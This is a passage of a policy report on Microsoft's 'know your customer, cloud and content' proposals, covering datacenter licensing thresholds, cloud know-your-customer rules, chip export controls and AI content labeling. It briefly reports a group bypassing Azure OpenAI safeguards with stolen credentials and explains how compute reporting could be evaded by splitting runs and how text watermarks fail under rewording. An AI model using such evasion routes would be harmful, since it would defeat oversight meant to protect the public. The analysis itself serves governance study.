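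A later federal order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), had better wording. President Biden issued it in his last week in office, telling the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal land they could lease to companies for frontier AI datacenters. Leases would require cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards for any property, including model weights, "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site". That covers training, testing and deployment, as well as unused copies stored on disk.

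These leases came close to the license Microsoft had described. Officials at NIST, the federal standards agency, would identify the security standards, whereas Microsoft had only named the subjects they should cover. Operators would also have to sign an agreement to help the government evaluate models on the site for national security risks. But a company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, and the order lasted only six months before President Trump revoked it in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dates the revoking order to July 23, 2025, and summarizes it as easing regulations and providing financial support.

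### How large a datacenter would count

A licensing law also has to say how large a datacenter can be before its operator needs a license. Microsoft gave no number, but it described an example of what it had in mind, the supercomputer near Des Moines that OpenAI used to develop its GPT models. The machine had more than 285,000 CPU cores, the general-purpose processors found in any computer, and more than 10,000 GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. Each GPU server could exchange 400 gigabits of data a second with the rest. When Microsoft announced the machine in 2020, it said only a handful of the world's listed supercomputers were as powerful, although Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* marks its fifth-place ranking as unconfirmed.

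Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, identified the GPUs as Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second of the kind that AI training uses. For 10,000 of them:

10,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters. Until the Commerce Department settled on its own definition, this meant any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, housed in a single datacenter and linked by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2023). A company had to disclose the cluster's location and total computing power but did not need permission to build or use it. The Iowa machine's connections were fast enough to meet this definition, but it had only one-eightieth of the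 required computing power.

The same order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. A cluster exactly at the line of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach that total in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, at its theoretical maximum, and in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent. The Iowa machine would need two and a half years even at full speed. The order was thus aimed at larger facilities than those that trained the models people were using in 2023. Epoch AI cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on roughly 25,000 A100s, the V100's successor, in one building at Cumming. Those chips together would have reached only about a thirteenth of the line.

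Today's large sites exceed the reporting threshold. Epoch estimates the whole Cumming site at 3.08 × 10²⁰ operations per second, about three times the threshold. By the same measure, the site was just below it in mid-2023, at roughly 8 × 10¹⁹. Epoch's timeline shows the site above the threshold by March 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the reporting requirement.

These comparisons depend on numerical precision, which the 2023 order didn't specify. Epoch's figure is for 8-bit operations, which use short and fairly imprecise numbers, while the V100 figure is for 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs about half as fast as 8-bit ones. In 16-bit operations, Cumming reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁰, which is still over the threshold and more than 120 times the capacity of the 2020 machine. But that total covers four buildings. If the two newest are equally powerful, each has about 1.1 × 10²⁰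 in 8-bit operations and half as much in 16-bit ones, so a single building could be above or below the threshold depending on which precision the regulator chose.

Companies can also spread training over several sites, as Google did in 2023 with the largest of its first Gemini models. A licensing rule applied to each datacenter separately could miss a cluster divided this way.

The January 2025 order on federal land defined a frontier AI datacenter as one that could, within a reasonable time, produce a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art. Unlike a fixed number, this definition keeps up with the technology. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, a rate that closes an eightyfold gap in a little over three years. But an operator deciding whether to apply for a license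 can't easily look up the state of the art, so a regulator would probably have to publish a number anyway and keep updating it.

### Whether there is a chokepoint

Nvidia's William Dally told the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing that no nation, "and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". American computing platforms might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, he said, but developers abroad had alternatives. When Senator Blumenthal compared AI with nuclear technology, where export controls restrict a few critical items, Dally replied that companies in Asia and Europe could also make AI chips. He said that if customers could not get chips from Nvidia, they would buy them elsewhere, programmers would start writing software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead.

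Nvidia would lose sales under tighter controls, so Dally had an interest in this argument. His argument also partly misses Microsoft's claim. A country can license the datacenters on its own territory without controlling the world's supply of chips, just as it can license a power station regardless of who built the turbines. The objection is stronger where it concerns developers leaving for a country with weaker rules.

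Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the success of their own scheme depended on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move elsewhere. Moving is slow for a company that has to build its own datacenters. At Cumming, more than six years passed between the first clearing of land and the opening of the newest buildings. Renting is much faster, so the outcome depends mainly on who else has frontier-scale datacenters and whether their governments would cooperate.

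Weights are a bigger problem for the license than chips. Dally and Microsoft agreed that people can easily carry weights across borders, but someone who has a copy also needs hardware to run it. At one byte per weight, the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 400 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and answer questions for a small group of users. Serving millions of people would take thousands of such servers, housed in a datacenter that a regulator could find. A datacenter license could therefore restrict who offers a powerful model to the public, but could do little about a small group with a stolen or downloaded copy.

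*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the companies that allocate training clusters also run finished models for customers, so the same record-keeping duties could in principle cover deployment. It also cites the argument that highly capable open-weight models have made this kind of control partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through one of a few cloud providers. Both points seem right, but the second is more serious for Microsoft's plan, which came to rely mainly on controlling deployment.

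### What an operator can see

The operator of a licensed datacenter still has to recognize which training runs need a license. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible. They proposed four roles for companies that supply computing power: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules by cutting off customers that break them. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments when they check identities, keep records and refuse service.

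Most of the necessary information is ordinary business data, such as billing records and basic measurements of how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues expected that operators could use this data to tell a large training run from the use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute the run had used. Operators could not tell what data a customer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Further research on "confidential computing" might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, an operator could help catch a developer that failed to give notice of a large run, but not one that gave notice and then skipped the safety tests.

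*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the calculation that a cloud provider would make for each customer:

operations = maximum speed of one chip × fraction of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days. The chips would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 2023 order's threshold for models. If the customer rents half the chips from each of two providers, each provider counts only about 5.2 × 10²⁵ and sees nothing unusual. For this reason the paper says providers would probably need a way to share information. Splitting a single run between two companies' datacenters is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, but a developer could do separate stages of training in different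 places.

The calculation also depends on the provider's honesty, since the provider compiles the records and does the arithmetic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, but that its accuracy is untested against people who try to evade it. The feasibility claim gives the order too much credit, because the order required only developers to report. For cloud providers, it told the Commerce Department to propose a rule, which covered foreign customers.

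### Chips for trusted datacenters

Smith also suggested using the datacenter license to control exports. At the hearing he said the United States led the world in chips, cloud infrastructure and foundation models, and probably needed export controls that covered the three together. He asked the senators to imagine a country other than China about which Washington had "some qualms". The government might let Nvidia sell chips there if the chips went to a datacenter run by a trusted company with a license for that use. The model would have to run securely in that datacenter, the operator would have to know its customers, and guardrails would prohibit certain uses.

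This would answer part of Dally's objection, because customers in that country could still use American technology and would have less reason to switch to other chips. It would also help with a problem Blumenthal raised, that companies could get around export controls by renting computing power from a cloud provider. Smith accepted that refusing a sale might send the buyer to another supplier, but he said that refusing to let customers abuse people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business".

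Export rules later adopted parts of the idea. In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a program that let approved foreign datacenters receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment, after a review that included their security and customers. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have gone further by giving trusted cloud companies broad permission to build datacenters abroad if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It continued to approve some exports individually, and later that year Microsoft said it had received licenses to ship Nvidia chips to its datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. These measures controlled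 chips leaving the country, and Microsoft still did not need a license to operate its datacenters in Iowa.

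## Knowing the customer: from banks to AI

A secure datacenter is of limited use if its operator will rent to anyone. Microsoft therefore borrowed a duty from banking, where, in its words, financial institutions must "verify customer identities, establish risk profiles, and monitor transactions" to help detect suspicious activity. Some of these requirements carry over to AI easily and others hardly at all.

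### What a bank does

When a small import company asks an American bank for an account, the bank collects the company's name, address and tax number and checks them against documents or databases. Because a company can hide the people behind it, a federal rule also makes the bank identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one person who controls it. In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed three changes to this rule, including one to how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

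The bank then asks what the account is for. If the company expects to pay two suppliers in Vietnam about $50,000 a month, the bank adds that to the company's risk profile. If dozens of cash deposits arrive instead, followed by transfers to a country where the company has no suppliers, the bank's software flags the account and an employee investigates. If the employee can't find an innocent explanation, the bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days, without telling the customer. The bank must also report cash transactions over $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious.

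Each step has a rough equivalent in AI, but it depends on what the customer is buying.

| Step | Bank | Company renting out chips | Company offering a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Name, address, tax number, owners | Much the same, usually backed by a large contract | Often just an email address and a payment card |
| Set a risk profile | Expected payments | Number of chips, length of the rental, whether the customer plans to train a model | Intended application, and whether it needs sensitive abilities |
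| Monitor | Amounts, dates, who paid whom | Chips in use, hours, network traffic | Requests and replies |
| Report | Suspicious activity and large cash transactions | Possibly, computing on the scale of a large training run | Nothing specific in Microsoft's plan |

Monitoring changes the most, because watching how people use a model intrudes further on their privacy than reading their bank statements. A bank statement shows that someone paid a clinic, while a chatbot's records may show what that person is afraid the clinic will find.

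Banks also have a better idea of what to look for, because they can draw on decades of prosecutions and on the warning signs that regulators publish. A company that runs a chatbot has much less evidence to judge by when someone asks how a toxin works, since the question could come from a nursing student, a novelist or someone planning a poisoning.

### Renting chips and using a model

In the blueprint, Microsoft treated two kinds of customer as one. It wrote that a cloud operator should know "the customers who are accessing the model", meaning people and businesses that use a finished model. In the next paragraph, it wrote that operators with such procedures could help assure regulators that developers had the right licenses, where the customer is a company renting chips to build or run a model.

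Perhaps a few dozen organizations could afford to rent enough chips for a frontier training run, whereas hundreds of millions of people send requests to finished models. A company renting chips might train a dangerous model without a license, and a person using a finished model might write convincing messages for a fraud. Checking the identity of the company renting the chips would not prevent the fraud.

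*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) addressed only the first kind. Published five months after the blueprint, it recommended that the US government require customer checks from companies that supply computing power, mainly cloud providers. It argued that controlling access to rented chips is more precise than controlling chip sales. A provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time, but an exporter can't do much about a chip once it has left the country.

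Microsoft's proposal that datacenter operators identify their customers is more convincing than its proposal to identify everyone who uses a model. The operators have few customers, mostly companies with large contracts, and already keep most of the necessary records. Identifying a model's users also raises the question of which company should do it.

### Who has to ask

Microsoft's blueprint assigns the duty to know the customer in two different ways. In the foreword, Smith gives it to whichever company "has a direct relationship with a customer", whether that company develops the model, provides the application or runs the cloud. The main text gives it to the cloud operator but concedes that who should collect and keep the data still has to be worked out. Microsoft repeated both versions in its July commitments, one under the licensing promise and the other under the customer-check promise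 that followed it.

By September, Smith had moved toward placing the know-your-customer duty on the cloud operator. He told senators that it "might be appropriate" to require operators to know who was accessing a highly capable model, at least in high-risk or sensitive cases. He said developers and companies running highly sensitive applications might also have the duty, "depending on the scenario", but did not say which scenarios.

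An example with four parties shows why the choice matters. A cloud provider rents chips to a developer, which runs a model on them. The developer sells access to the model to a startup that makes a letter-writing app, and a man uses the app to write fraudulent letters to pensioners.

The cloud provider knows the developer very well because it bills the developer every month, but it may not know about a startup that uses the developer's model. The developer knows the startup's name and payment details and can read the requests it sends. Those requests all arrive through the startup's account, so ten thousand users look like one customer unless the startup attaches a separate identifier to each. Only the startup has a user's email address and perhaps card number. It is also the smallest company in the chain and probably has no staff assigned to detect criminal use.

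Under the foreword's rule, the startup would check the man, the developer would check the startup, and the cloud provider would check the developer, so each company would question a customer it already bills. Under a literal reading of Smith's testimony, the cloud provider would have to know the man, who is three steps away. It could do so only if the startup and the developer passed on his details. A few cloud companies would then hold the identities of a great many people, along with lists of their customers' customers. A developer might reasonably object to giving its customer list to a cloud provider that sells competing products.

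The chain is sometimes shorter. Someone who uses ChatGPT deals directly with the developer, OpenAI. A business that buys access to an OpenAI model through Azure deals with Microsoft, which both provides the cloud and sells the access.

The foreword's version seems more workable, provided that companies further down the chain must also answer for the businesses they supply. When one bank processes payments for another, it examines the other bank's controls but does not normally investigate each of that bank's depositors. A developer could likewise require the startup to screen its users, and stop serving the startup if it refused. This wouldn't catch a man who gave a false name and behaved normally until he had his letters, but it would give the startup a reason to notice if one account produced 5,000 letters to pensioners.

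### Reporting a large training run

Microsoft suggested that providers who rent out chips might report customers' "substantial uses of compute that are consistent with large training runs" so that a regulator could investigate further. It called this one possible approach and did not say how much compute would count as substantial.

Suppose a customer rents 32,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them at 40 percent of their maximum speed for 90 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is:

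32,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 9.95 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 10²⁶, the figure in both the 2023 executive order and California's current law. But with a strict threshold of 10²⁶, the provider would not have to report the customer until the 91st day. If the chips had run at 41 percent, the customer would have crossed the threshold within the 90 days. The provider can count chips and hours exactly but may have to estimate how hard the chips worked from electricity use or hardware measurements, and an error of one percentage point could change when it reports the customer.

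The provider also knows who paid. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $138 million, so the customer is unlikely to be a complete stranger. But the provider can't tell from the bill what the chips are used for, which could be training a language model, simulating the weather or running a popular chatbot. Usage patterns help only partly, as the previous section explained, and one provider can't see what the customer has rented from another.

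Banks solved a version of this problem decades ago. They must report cash transactions over $10,000 even if they suspect nothing, much as a provider would report a large training run. They must also add up a customer's cash deposits each day, and a customer who splits deposits to avoid a report commits a crime called structuring. Microsoft proposed no equivalent. A regulator could create one by setting the reporting threshold well below the size of run it cared about and adding up reports from different providers. Providers would also have to identify the customer's owners. Otherwise, the customer could rent half of the chips through one shell company and half through another.

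The provider's report may also come too late if it is sent after the customer has used 10²⁶ operations, because the model may be finished and its weights already copied. Customers usually reserve clusters large enough for this much computation well in advance, so a provider could report the reservation instead. Some reports would be false alarms because customers changed their plans, but the regulator would have time to ask whether the developer had a license.

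### How much watching this would take

In an interview for TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, warned of the "Orwellian" surveillance needed to stop developers from training frontier systems without permission. He also doubted that other countries, China in particular, would follow the same rules. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he called for a looser approach, with continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. He finished that study before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their plans, as he noted in Technology Liberation Front's *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023), where he rejected "extremist global government solutions".

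A duty to report companies that rent 32,000 chips would expose little about any private person, and the provider already has the billing records, so "Orwellian" is too strong a word for it. Thierer's argument is stronger if the government wants to find everyone who trains a dangerous model. Someone can buy chips and run them in a private building, so officials would also have to trace chip sales and look for unusual electricity use. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models with less computing power, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the reports would begin to cover university labs and small firms.

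His objection applies most strongly to monitoring the people who use finished models. Smith acknowledged that lawmakers would have to weigh security and crime prevention against privacy and freedom of expression. He proposed to "target regulation at those use cases that pose the greatest risk" and add adequate safeguards, which he thought would make a balance possible.

A company that reports only high-risk uses of its models still has to find them, and someone writing to pensioners to defraud them won't describe the project as fraud. If the company searches all requests for such uses, it has to monitor everybody. The alternative is to require an identity check for sensitive abilities. Ordinary users could then remain largely anonymous, while a company that wanted a model with fewer restrictions on biology or hacking would have to prove who it was and explain why it needed one. OpenAI moved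 in this direction in 2025, when it began requiring some organizations to verify their identity with a government ID before using its most advanced models through the API.

An identity check at that point fits Smith's reply well, but it works best for abilities that few people legitimately need. Fraud mostly depends on ordinary writing, and it wouldn't make sense to require an ID check for that.

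Experience in banking also suggests that companies will report too much. A bank may pay a heavy penalty for missing a criminal but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. An AI company with similar incentives would probably report many conversations to the government that had nothing to do with crime.

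American law also protects bank records and cloud records differently. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank records. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud companies to give the government their customers' content or account records unless an exception applies, such as a warrant or another legal order. Congress could write a new exception for AI, but Microsoft's proposal doesn't discuss the conflict.

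### Foreign customers of American clouds

The federal government began considering customer checks for cloud companies before Microsoft published its blueprint. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, Trump (2021) signed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers, not AI. They were renting American servers to launch attacks from inside the country, then disappearing before investigators could trace them.

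President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added AI to this older plan. It told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that he had acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats from abroad. That helps explain why the provision covered only foreign customers. Microsoft's plan did not distinguish between foreign and American customers, and a president would probably need a new law to extend the reporting requirement to Americans.

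Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a model counted only if it passed both of the order's thresholds: 10²⁶ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for the cluster. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined maximum of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have used them for a year and performed about four times 10²⁶ operations without triggering a report under this interim definition.

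In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the industry's term for renting out basic computing power, storage and networks. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* lists the main duties. A provider would have to create a customer identification program, keep track of all its customers' identities, verify those of foreign customers, and make sure foreign resellers had their own programs. It would also have to report certain transactions involving large AI models.

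The required information included a customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address. A provider would generally have had to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that the government could also impose "special measures" to restrict malicious foreign actors' access to American cloud services.

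The Commerce Department's proposed rule resembled the know-your-customer rules for banks, but it was broader than Microsoft's idea in some ways and narrower in others. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, pointed out that its "expansive" definition of infrastructure as a service included proxy services, content delivery networks and companies that translate web addresses into numbers. Most of these have nothing to do with training AI. The definition of a large model was also broad, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical thresholds later, so companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how often they would have to report.

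*BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024) put the number of comments at nearly 500. BSA, a software industry group, wanted a narrower rule with lower costs, and Amazon Web Services raised security concerns. Microsoft argued for targeted know-your-customer requirements for cloud providers, which is consistent with Smith's testimony.

The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI model. This would spare providers from inspecting customers' work, but a customer with something to hide could sign a false statement. The certification would still have some value, because prosecutors can often prove that someone lied on a form more easily than they can prove what a model was for.

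Other commenters questioned whether identity checks would work. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology stressed their drawbacks as a deterrent to abuse. It saw more potential in the proposal's exemption from the identification requirement for providers that run an approved program to detect and deter abuse. It asked the department to specify what such a program must contain and to give providers due process before revoking approval. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2024), conceded that identification alone would not prevent every malicious use but considered it an appropriate first step. It advised the government to finish the identification rules before turning to AI reports, whose purpose it thought needed a clearer explanation.

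CSET's advice looks sensible in retrospect. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. A later White House notice continued the underlying national emergency and recorded the revocation, but it still listed the 2021 order among the steps taken under that emergency. The part of the proposal on identifying customers therefore kept its legal basis, even though the order that had called for the part on AI was gone.

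### California's computing clusters

California came closer to applying Microsoft's idea to all customers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, set out duties for operators of computing clusters with fast internal connections and a maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

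The operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to check this information again each time the customer returned for more computing on that scale. It would also have had to record the internet addresses the customer logged in from, keep its records for seven years, and give them to the state attorney general on request. The operator would have had to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

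This bill is the closest any American legislature has come to requiring bank-style checks on people who rent chips. The checks covered customers' identity and purpose, applied to Californians as well as foreigners, and let the provider act. Unlike Microsoft's proposal, the bill did not require routine reports of large training runs, so the attorney general would have had to know which customers to ask about. It also did not cover people who use finished models.

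As the 32,000-chip customer shows, the wording was hard to apply, because almost any group of chips is "sufficient" to train a covered model if the customer keeps it long enough, and the bill didn't specify how long to assume. An operator would have had to rely partly on what the customer said it planned to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, for reasons that went well beyond these duties. SB 53, the narrower law California passed the next year, puts duties on developers but doesn't require cloud companies to make comparable customer checks.

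### Remote access to chips

Customer checks eventually became federal law through export controls. For years, those controls had the gap that Blumenthal raised at the 2023 hearing, since a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent one in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

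The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, took a step toward closing the gap. Under the rule, cloud providers had to treat helping certain foreign companies train a model with controlled weights as a red flag. The customer might send the weights without a license to a place that required one, and the provider could share responsibility for the violation. The Trump administration abandoned the rule but kept requiring customer checks in individual cases. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the administration in practice imposed many of the same conditions country by country or case by case.

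A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China required exporters seeking a license to show, among other things, that the recipient would use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer itself could therefore be the company checking the customers, which seems a weak arrangement unless American officials can inspect its records.

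The broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that datacenters, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers". This includes finding out whether anyone from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. The check is similar to the bank's search for the owners behind an import company.

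An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a datacenter that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, the government multiplies its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a score of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The threshold is therefore:

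12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The 32,000 chips in the earlier example are more than 42 times the rule's threshold. A customer with 750 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers far smaller customers than any earlier American proposal for reporting frontier training. It also covers people who run finished models, because the threshold is based on the chips' speed, not the work they complete.

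The rule covers some attempts to stay below its threshold by dividing the work, because it adds together the computing power of "linked data centers" that share resources as a single system. A datacenter that starts serving such customers after its chips arrive may need a license at that point. Datacenters that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers might still stay below the threshold at each one, since no provider would see the total.

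An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to suggest products and posts. To rely on it, a provider has to know what its customer is computing, which it can't easily see. A customer could describe its work as recommendations and use some of the chips to train a language model. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can't protect itself by deliberately ignoring warning signs, but it may still have to decide how far to trust a customer's word.

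The Bureau of Industry and Security described the aim of its rule as preventing companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). This is narrower than what Microsoft wanted. The rule mainly concerns overseas datacenters and where a customer's owners are based. It doesn't cover whether the customer has a license for its model, and an American company renting 32,000 chips in Iowa would have nothing to report under it.

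### What Microsoft did with its own customers

In July 2023, Microsoft promised to support know-your-customer rules for AI, but it did not commit to checking anyone. In the same document, it made a stronger cybersecurity promise, to invest in "preventing, detecting, and disrupting abusive and malicious use" of its AI products and infrastructure through process, technical and legal controls.

Microsoft was already screening some customers. When it introduced the Azure OpenAI Service, businesses had to apply for access and describe how they planned to use it. Microsoft later opened the service more widely but kept an application process for customers that wanted to weaken or turn off certain safety filters. By default, software also checks customers' requests for signs of abuse, and Microsoft employees may review those it flags. This process is fairly close to how a bank identifies customers,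 asks their purpose and monitors their activity, although the usual penalty is loss of access and there is no general duty to tell a regulator.

Monitoring has found people whom an application form would probably have missed. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had identified hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using OpenAI's services, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft recognized the groups from its work tracking cyberattacks. Smith had described this method to the Senate the previous September, saying that leading cloud companies used digital indicators and machine learning to look for malicious actors and disable their accounts.

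In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, bypass its safeguards and sell access to others, who made harmful images. Because the accounts belonged to real customers, Microsoft could have verified every account holder's identity without learning who was sending the requests.

In another case, Microsoft knew who the customer was. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content,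 because of the company's privacy commitments.

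## Knowing the content: labels for AI-made media

The third KY3C duty, know your content, protects the people who see or hear what a model makes, while the other two control who can use powerful models and where they run. Most of the people it protects have never dealt with the company behind the model. Microsoft wanted the law to require a label or other mark on images, video and audio that AI has produced, and on some kinds of original material that AI has altered.

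The labeling duty wouldn't depend on a license, which matters because a convincing fake doesn't require a frontier model. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the September 2023 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar describes a scam against someone she knew, whose child was deployed with the Marines. A caller using a fake voice asked for money. Smith told her that people should have the right to know if a phone call comes from AI, but a criminal is unlikely to tell them.

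### Who would label what

In the blueprint, Microsoft called for labels in "important scenarios" but didn't specify who would add them. In his testimony, Smith assigned this to "deployers of AI systems", at least where there was a significant risk of harm. A deployer could be the company that runs an image generator or the political campaign that publishes the image. Only the company can mark every image when it is generated, but it can't tell whether a picture of a flooded street will end up on a novel's cover or in a false report about a hurricane. A workable law would therefore have the company mark every image and have publishers add visible labels in the riskier cases.

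Senator John Kennedy asked whether people had a right to know that a "robot" had generated what they were looking at. Smith said yes for audio, video and images, but thought the written word "a little more complex". He said that if AI helps with a first draft, "you make it your own", and compared this to a senator giving a speech without announcing which paragraph the staff wrote.

Kennedy also wanted people to know who owned the robot. Smith generally agreed, but asked the senators to consider anonymous political speech, noting that the Federalist Papers first appeared under a pseudonym. This exception concerned naming the owner, so a label could still disclose that AI had made a political video without identifying the person who asked for it.

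### How a signed record works

Smith named two techniques, provenance records and watermarks. The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft founded with Adobe, the BBC, Intel and others. Suppose someone asks an image generator for the picture of the flooded street:

1. The generator makes the picture, and its software computes a hash of the file, a short code that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes.
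2. The software writes a record, called a manifest, that contains the hash and details such as the tool, the date and the fact that AI made the picture.
3. The company signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

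If someone has repainted part of the street, the hashes won't match. If they have also rewritten the manifest to fit the new picture, the signature check will fail, because only the company has the key. A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that this doesn't prove the picture is true. Viewers still have to decide whether they trust the signer.

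The same method can authenticate real photographs. Nvidia's William Dally told Klobuchar that cameras and audio recorders could sign what they capture, which he called the "flip side of watermarks". Several Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone now support the C2PA standard.

### How a watermark differs

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, unlike a manifest, which accompanies it. An encoder adds a pattern by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder can often find it even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. The pattern can usually hold little more than an ID number, but that number can be used to find a copy of the manifest in the company's database, so Young and colleagues recommend using both techniques together.

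One common method of marking AI-written text influences the model's choice of words. Before each word, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the model more likely to choose a green word. Anyone with the key can later count the green words, which would make up about half of ordinary text. If 140 out of 200 words are green, the probability of getting so many by chance is less than one in ten million. If 14 out of 20 are green, the same proportion, the probability is about 6 percent, which is too high to justify accusing a student of cheating.

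Rewording a passage also replaces many of the green words, so *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, rates this method as fragile. OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided not to deploy it, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Smith's doubts about labeling text therefore had a technical basis, in addition to the reason he gave.

### Where labels get lost

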